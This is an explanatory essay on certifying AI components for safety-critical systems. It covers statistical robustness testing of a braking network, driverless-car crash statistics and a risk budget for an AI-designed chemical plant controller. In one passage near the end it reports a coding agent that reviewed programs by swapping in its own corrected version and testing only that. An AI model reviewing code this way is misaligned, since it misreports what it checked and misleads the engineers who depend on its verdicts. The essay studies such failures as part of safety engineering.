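An automatic emergency brake stops a car when its sensors detect a pedestrian or another obstacle and the driver does not react. Many of these systems use a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose certifying such a network in two stages. First, a regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which that limit applies. The developer then uses a statistical tool called RoMA to show that the network stays within the limit.

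This separation is useful because people can dispute the limit before anyone measures the network, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test after every software update without seeing how the network works inside. The example limit of one failure in a billion hours is harder to defend, because Levy and Perl borrow it from aviation, where it applies to calculations that leave out software errors.

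### Dividing the limit among driving conditions

Levy and Perl weight each condition by how often the car meets it:

P(failure) ≈ the sum over conditions of [exposure weight × P(failure in that condition)] ≤ the limit

They list three conditions: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1. They describe the other weights only as "high" and "low", so the numbers in this table are invented.

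| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Failures per billion hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

Errors in the weights, meaning the share of driving hours assigned to each condition, matter as much as errors in the network. In a sunny city with glare in 20% of driving hours, glare alone would cause 1.6 failures per billion hours and break the limit. The sum also leaves out combinations of conditions. If glare and scratches occur independently, they coincide in 0.05% of hours. If the network failed once in every 1,000 of those hours, they alone would produce 500 times as many failures as the whole budget allows. Braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end crash, would need its own line in the budget.

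The units do not match either, because the limit is per hour and RoMA gives a failure probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a failure, the network could misread only about one image in 100 trillion. A brake that compares several images before acting could tolerate more errors, but a scratch affects all of those images in the same way. Levy and Perl do not explain how to convert one figure into the other.

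Levy and Perl's case study has no measured results. It doesn't specify a network, sample size or failure rate, and they leave certification of a real system to future work.

### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes about 1,000 copies with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label. A copy fails if this score exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. RoMA then fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates the share of the area under the curve that lies above the threshold. In one example, the average score was 49.9% and the standard deviation was 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which implies that about 4% of altered images would fail.

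The scores followed a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. For the others, RoMA transforms the scores mathematically and checks them again. If they still do not fit, it returns no result. It returned results for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

For a failure probability of one in a billion, the threshold has to be six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 samples from a normal curve is usually only about 3.2 above it, so the estimate relies on extrapolating well beyond the data. Suppose that one altered image in 100,000 falls into a small pocket of inputs that the network badly misreads. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing the pocket. The scores could then fit a normal curve very well and give an estimate of one failure in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow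 weakness could lead to "falsely certifying an unsafe system".

RoMA has performed well at much higher failure rates. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared it with an exact method on six small networks that failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs, and the results differed by at most one percentage point. For the most reliable network, RoMA gave a failure rate of 9.6% instead of 10.6%, an error about 10 million times one in a billion. Levy and Perl's summary suggests that the comparison included the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, but the exact method ran out of time on all five that were tested.

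RoMA is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying extreme reliability. In Levy and Katz's experiment, the network failed on 2.9% of altered cat images and 0.6% of altered truck images. A developer could use a similar difference between pedestrians and cyclists to decide what to train the network on next.

### From one image to every pedestrian

A braking network has to recognise pedestrians in general, not just in one photograph. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA by averaging its results over 100 images from each category. The network tested scored between 99.52% and 99.91%, depending on the category. However, gRoMA skips any image that the network misclassifies even without alteration, and this network misclassified 6.3% of its test images. Levy and Perl's procedure for the brake also starts from correctly classified images. A pedestrian whom the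 network never recognises would therefore not lower the score.

To limit the sampling error, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, it gives:

P(the true failure rate exceeds the measured average by more than t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The number of samples n must be ln(100)/(2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, for a margin t of one in a billion and 99% confidence. At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate this number in advance, but do not give it.

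Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples partly because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. The failure-free test formula requires only 4.6 billion samples for the same limit per image, and a large computer could simulate that many. But a billion altered copies of 100 photographs show only 100 scenes, so they reveal little about pedestrians who look different from those in the photographs.

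With 100 images and a margin of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the true failure rate is outside the margin. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz report a chance of less than 0.16% because they assume every image's score lies within five standard deviations of the average. A single image that the network handles very badly could break that assumption.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that their certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and that a regulator may choose a range that omits real dangers. If the scores do not fit a normal curve, they suggest narrowing the range until the scores fit and marking the excluded conditions as uncertified. For a brake, those conditions might be the worst glare, where the car most needs another safeguard.

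A brake that backs up a human driver may not need such an extreme figure. If the driver fails to brake for somebody once in 100,000 hours, and the network misses one in 10,000 of those people, both fail together once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the network's miss rate at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 independent encounters without a miss. But low sun can blind both the driver and the camera, which would make joint failures more common.

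### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

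Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It can reach conclusions sooner than the RAND calculation implies by counting less severe crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
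| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95% confidence, the reduction is at least 85%.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and calculates the human crash rate from police and mileage records for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

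The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Average human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

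Critics, including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), point out that empty cars make injuries less likely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. If the same ratio of 44 to 28 held for Waymo's injury crashes, filling every car would cut its 82% reduction to about 72%. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes as well would leave a reduction of about 59%, which is still a clear advantage for Waymo.

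Another possible objection is that Waymo's new cars compete with old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* answers this with insurance data from 25.3 million miles.

Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for the newest ones, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These results apply only to the roads where Waymo drives, which Quartz (2026) describes as urban and pre-mapped. Waymo notes that its current cities get little or no snow.

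Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and their rate is only 48% below that of human drivers. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. Abrupt braking could explain some of the difference, although Jang found no sign of it in the data.

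### Why driving cannot show one in a billion

At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes in that time, which is enough to see whether a car is much safer. Over the same period, a brake that fails once in a billion hours would fail 0.01 times on average. One that fails 100 times as often would fail about once on average, with a one in three chance of not failing at all. So 11 million hours without a failure would not be enough to determine which of the two failure rates a brake has.

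The three billion failure-free hours needed to support the lower rate amount to 75 billion miles. Waymo would take about 370 years to drive that far at its pace in the first half of 2026. All the vehicles in the United States together cover that distance in about nine days, but using them to collect the evidence would mean the whole country relied on the brake before the rate had been supported.

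A regulator could instead set the limit relative to human drivers. Waymo's record already supports a limit of one fifth of the human rate of serious crashes, at least in the cities where it now operates and if new software is no worse than the old. But that record covers the whole car, so it doesn't show how much of the failure budget braking uses. Nor can such a record justify putting the first cars on the road, since they have to be driven to produce it.

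### Numbers and argument in the automotive standards

Three standards each cover part of the case for a car's safety before release. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. For the most dangerous hazards, it sets a target of less than one random hardware failure in 100 million hours, ten times looser than Levy and Perl's limit for the network. For design errors, it relies on development assurance.

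ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian in glare. Developers choose their own acceptance criteria and must justify them. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider this the crucial gap for learned components. They also doubt that a neural network for a real-world task could be perfect, because its failures are too easy to find. In a two-channel system, the network would therefore have to be the channel that engineers test, and the possibly perfect backup would have to be something simpler.

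UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle but sets no overall failure rate. A result from RoMA could support one claim in that case, but the developer would still have to argue that the test conditions match those on the road. Waymo similarly treats its crash statistics as a check on past performance and uses a safety case to argue that a new version is safe enough to release.

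## A worked risk budget for a controller designed with AI

The car brake's limit of one failure in a billion hours came from another industry. Engineers at a chemical plant can instead derive a limit from the harm they want to prevent. In this invented example, a reaction vessel may explode if its pressure rises too far. A shutdown controller measures the pressure and closes a valve on the feed line. If that fails, a relief valve opens and lets gas escape. An AI drafted the controller's code and the plant's hazard analysis.

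The company and its regulator tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years. Overpressure occurs once in ten years, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. An explosion requires an overpressure and the failure of both protections:

1/10 per year × 1/100 × P(controller fails) ≤ 1/100,000 per year

The controller may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 100. Process engineers call this method layer of protection analysis. Purdue University teaches it as a simplified event tree in which an accident occurs only if every independent layer fails.

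The controller's limit depends equally on the relief valve's failure probability and the tolerated explosion rate. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives 1 in 100 as a screening value for relief valve failure, but the published figures behind it range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. If this plant's relief valve actually fails 1 time in 10, explosions will happen ten times as often as the plant tolerates, even if the controller meets its limit. Beedle analyses a similar vessel for which the company tolerates only one event in a million years. At that rate, the controller here could fail only once in 1,000 demands.

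The engineers divide the controller's limit as follows.

| Part | Failures allowed per 1,000 demands | Explosions per million years | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensors | 2 | 2 | Field failure data and regular tests |
| Logic hardware | 0.5 | 0.5 | Field failure data and self-checks |
| Software | 1 | 1 | Simulated demands without a failure |
| Shutdown valve | 4 | 4 | Field failure data and regular tests |
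| Reserve | 2.5 | 2.5 | None, since it covers what the other lines omit |
| Total | 10 | 10 | |

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure limits for the safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4. The equipment maker PR electronics lists the ranges.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
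|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Pepperl+Fuchs explains that the middle column applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, which includes this controller. A failure probability of exactly 1 in 100 is the lowest in SIL 1, and SIL 2 starts just below it. Without the reserve, the four parts add up to 7.5 in 1,000, so the engineers should build to SIL 2.

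For software, a level is mostly a set of required working methods, as in aviation. A SIL 2 label on the controller's software therefore shows which methods its developers used, and a separate test has to support the figure of 1 in 1,000. The draft third edition of the standard's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), nevertheless lets a developer claim the target figure for a safety function after meeting all the standard's requirements.

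### Evidence for each line

A shutdown valve that has stuck open stays hidden until the next test, on average for half the interval between tests, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

If the shutdown valve sticks once in 125 years on average and the plant tests it every year, the average chance that it is stuck when needed is 4 in 1,000, which uses the whole budget line. Testing it every two years would double that chance to 8 in 1,000 and exceed the line by 4 in 1,000, which is more than the reserve can cover.

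The failure rates come from operating experience. SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* describes a Norwegian collection of field data on sensors, logic units and valves, with contributions from oil companies. The data are less useful if the vessel contains something unusually sticky.

The controller has two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Each fails on 1 in 100 demands. If 10% of those failures have a shared cause, both sensors fail on 1.1 in 1,000 demands, well within their allocation in the risk budget. At 20%, both fail on 2.06 in 1,000, just over the allocation. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives shared-cause percentages derived from operating experience, along with checklists for each type of equipment.

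Under the failure-free test formula, the software line needs 4,603 simulated overpressures without a failure for 99% confidence. A computer can run that many in a day, but the simulator may not include every kind of overpressure. Suppose a fifth of real overpressures are of a kind the simulator lacks, and the software fails on 1 in 20 of those. The software then fails on 1% of real demands, which uses the controller's entire limit, even though it passed every simulated test.

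Tests also miss some hardware failures that only a real demand reveals, often because of a design error (Lundteigen, 2007). For example, a valve may close easily during a test at normal pressure but jam at high pressure. The reserve has to cover these failures and periods when somebody switches the controller off for repairs. If the plant keeps running, 22 hours a year with the controller off uses the whole reserve.

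### Ways to divide the limit

Many other divisions would add up to 10 in 1,000. The simplest is equal shares, which would give each of the four parts about 1.9 in 1,000 after the reserve is set aside. The logic hardware would then have nearly four times its current allowance, but the plant would have to test the shutdown valve more than twice a year.

Designers can also set the shares by cost. If keeping a part below probability p costs c/p, as in the airliner example, the cheapest shares are again in proportion to the square root of c. The division in the table is cheapest if c is 16 for the sensors, 1 for the logic hardware, 4 for the software and 64 for the valve. Equal shares would then cost 51% more. Shares in direct proportion to c would also cost 51% more, because they give the valve three quarters of the allowance and leave the logic hardware about 1%, though they may seem fairer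 to the team with the hardest job. Real costs rise less smoothly than c/p, since at some point the plant has to buy a second valve.

Optimisation software can handle systems with many parts and many routes to an accident. *A convex multi-objective optimization method for reliability allocation in fault tree analysis* (Jovancic, 2026) applies it to a simplified reactor with a limit of one core damage accident in 100,000 years. Designers rarely know costs at an early stage, so the method uses reliability as a stand-in for cost. When the objective was similar reliability everywhere, nearly every safety system received a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. When the objective was to spread the risk evenly over the possible accidents, the systems' failure probabilities ranged from 1.7 in 100,000 to 3 in 10. Both results met the limit, so an engineer has to decide which objective to use. The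 method also ignores common-cause failure, so its results could understate the risk for any plant with redundant equipment.

Engineers can also spend money on learning more about a part. In *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Uncertainty Budgeting in System Design*, Opgenoord and Willcox set one budget for risk and another for the cost of reducing uncertainty, then calculate which uncertain inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. In the chemical plant, the best part to study is probably the relief valve, whose published failure figures span a factor of 10,000. Evidence that it fails at most 1 time in 200 would lower the calculated explosion rate as much as halving every line of the controller's budget.

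### A cause that the hazard analysis missed

The calculation so far treats the controller and the relief valve as independent. Suppose both are connected to the vessel through the same pipe, and the product occasionally solidifies in it. While the pipe is blocked, the sensors show normal pressure and the relief valve cannot release gas. If the pipe is blocked 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, an overpressure coincides with a blockage once in 10,000 years.

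Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI's hazard analysis missed a cause like this. By the formula for a flawed argument, it adds

5% × 1/10,000 per year = 5 explosions per million years

The added 5 is half the total budget of 10. It raises the sum to 15, or to 12.5 if the plant never needs the reserve. A better controller would not help much, because even a perfect one would not remove the 5. The 5 is also an average over two cases, one where such a cause exists and one where it doesn't. If it does exist, explosions are about 11 times as frequent as the company and regulator agreed to tolerate.

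The 5% is a judgement, and a budget for a plant analysed without AI needs the same line, perhaps with a different number.

The most effective remedy may be a rupture disc, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure. If the engineers fit one on its own connection to the vessel, and it fails 1 time in 10 whatever the cause of the overpressure, the total falls from 15 explosions per million years to 1.5. The disc helps only if the missed cause does not disable it too. For example, a reaction too fast for any opening to relieve would defeat all three protections.

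### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The company could also have a second AI look for causes that the first one missed. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of missing the blocked pipe. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models make the same error:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

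Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Those correlations give the following results for the plant.

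| Review of the hazard analysis | Chance that both miss the cause | Explosions per million years from a missed cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5 |
| Model from the same family | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Model from another family | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Fully independent reviewer | 0.25% | 0.25 |

Models may not miss hazards in the same way they misjudge statements, so the table only illustrates the size of the effect. In the experiment, choosing models from different families made little difference. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, using different families raised the figure slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the company would learn more by testing a particular pair on known hazards than by checking who developed each model.

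Other measurements show that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges together provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

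Shared coding errors matter if the company runs several AI-written versions of the controller's code and takes a vote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs delivered only about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when every program came from the same model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted value, which is a concern for a shutdown controller because it has to act at extreme values.

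A reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models, both since superseded, write and review solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Claude Opus 4.7's review raised the share of correct solutions from GPT-5.5 from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13. Claude's review of its own solutions left its share unchanged. A company can avoid some of this damage by letting the reviewer report faults but not rewrite the code.

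Two different reviewers can still find more errors than one reviewer used twice. In an experiment with 150 planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a review by the model that wrote the material plus one by another model caught 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may have come from using a more skilled reviewer rather than two different ones. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors. If it missed the same share of overlooked causes at the plant, it would reduce the 5 explosions per million years only to about 2.2, which would use nearly all the reserve.

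A reviewer that is allowed to run the code may not test it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 sessions in which the agent used commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that version. The engineers should therefore run the controller's tests themselves, on the exact program that the plant will install.

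One check takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The engineers can ask each model, in separate sessions, whether the valve closes fast enough and whether it closes too slowly. If both models say yes to both questions, each is wrong about one of them. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Someone still has to time the valve, because the check can't expose an error when both models consistently say that a slow valve is fast.

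### The best of 1,000 designs

An AI can propose 1,000 designs for a component and estimate the failure probability of each. Picking the design with the lowest estimate makes it look safer than it is, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose all 1,000 designs actually fail once in 10,000 demands. The estimates have log-normal errors with a σ of 1, which means that about two thirds of them are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically 3.24 standard deviations below the middle, so the best design appears to fail with probability

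1/10,000 × e^(−3.24) ≈ 4 in a million

| Designs compared | Typical estimate for the apparent best | Understatement of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 10 | 21 in a million | 5 times |
| 100 | 8 in a million | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 4 in a million | 25 times |

If the component's limit were 1 in 100,000, about 11 of the 1,000 designs would appear to meet it, although all of them fail ten times too often. The draft of IEC 61508 would block the most extreme claims, because it does not allow a claimed failure probability below 1 in 100,000 for a single complex system. But the same bias can affect the modest figures in the controller's budget. Suppose the engineers choose the shutdown valve with the lowest estimated failure probability from ten equally good models, with half as much estimation error as before, and that estimate is 4 in 1,000. The true figure is probably about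 8.6 in 1,000, an overrun nearly twice the reserve.

Real designs differ in quality, so the search is still worthwhile. If the true risks vary as much as the estimation errors do, around the same middle value of 1 in 10,000, the design that looks best out of 1,000 appears to fail about once in a million demands. It actually fails about once in 100,000, which is still ten times less often than a typical design.

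The engineers can correct this bias by estimating the winner's risk again with an evaluation model that the AI did not use in the search. If the new model's errors are independent of the old one's, it will typically give the correct risk of 1 in 10,000 in the first example. If the two models share a simulator or a failure database, some of the bias remains. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the winner's estimated risk would still be five times too low. The engineers also have to keep the second model out of the search. If they send each rejected design back to the AI and check its replacement with the second model, that model becomes part of the search, and after ten attempts the lowest estimate is again about five times too low.

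### Qualifying the AI as a tool

IEC 61508 has rules for the tools that developers use, which fall into three classes (EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*). T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the program. T2 tools check the design or the program and can miss errors but not create them. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in the program, so developers need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification.

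An AI that writes the controller's code is in effect a T3 tool, and one that only reviews it is T2. The AI that drafted the hazard analysis is harder to classify. It writes no code, so a developer could put it in T1, where the standard requires no qualification. EL-Sayed considers this a weakness of the classification, because errors in a safety analysis tool can also affect safety. In this plant, the hazard analysis AI accounts for the largest extra line in the budget, yet as a T1 tool it would have the lightest requirements.

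The draft third edition bases the requirements on three questions: how a tool's errors could affect the product, how serious the effect on safety would be, and how well users can detect the errors. According to EL-Sayed, a tool that generates part of a safety function at the second of four levels of safety impact needs no qualification if users detect its errors directly in its output. If users cannot detect the errors, the tool needs the second of four confidence levels. This favours using AI to write code, which tests and proofs can check, over using it to list hazards.

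Qualifying the AI itself would be difficult. A language model has no precise specification, and a long history of successful use has little value if the vendor replaces the model every few months. The current standard requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool. The company should therefore record which model version produced each document, and repeat its tests on known hazards and planted errors before changing versions.

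The third edition will not settle these questions. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on the independence of the people who check safety work, but the new edition mainly refers readers to other guidance on artificial intelligence. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

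### Correcting the budget during operation

Real overpressures are too rare to confirm that the controller meets its limit. Confirming this at 95% confidence would require 299 consecutive overpressures without a controller failure, which would take about 3,000 years.

Routine tests provide evidence much sooner. Suppose the company has 40 shutdown valves of the same type and tests each one every year. In five years it collects 200 valve-years of data, in which it should find about 1.6 stuck valves at the assumed rate. If it finds five, the assumed rate is probably too low, because at that rate it would find five or more only 2.4% of the time. Five failures suggest a failure probability of 12.5 in 1,000, which exceeds the budget for the whole controller. The company could then test the valves every three months, which would reduce the probability to about 3.1 in 1,000.

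The engineers should also track the number of overpressures. At the assumed rate of one in ten years, the probability of three or more in the first five years is 1.4%. That many would be a reason to recheck the hazard analysis, since the overpressures may have a cause that the AI did not list. For the controller, a maintenance log and a yearly recalculation would achieve most of what continual monitoring is meant to do in *CENTRY*, provided that somebody has the authority to stop the plant when the total exceeds the limit.
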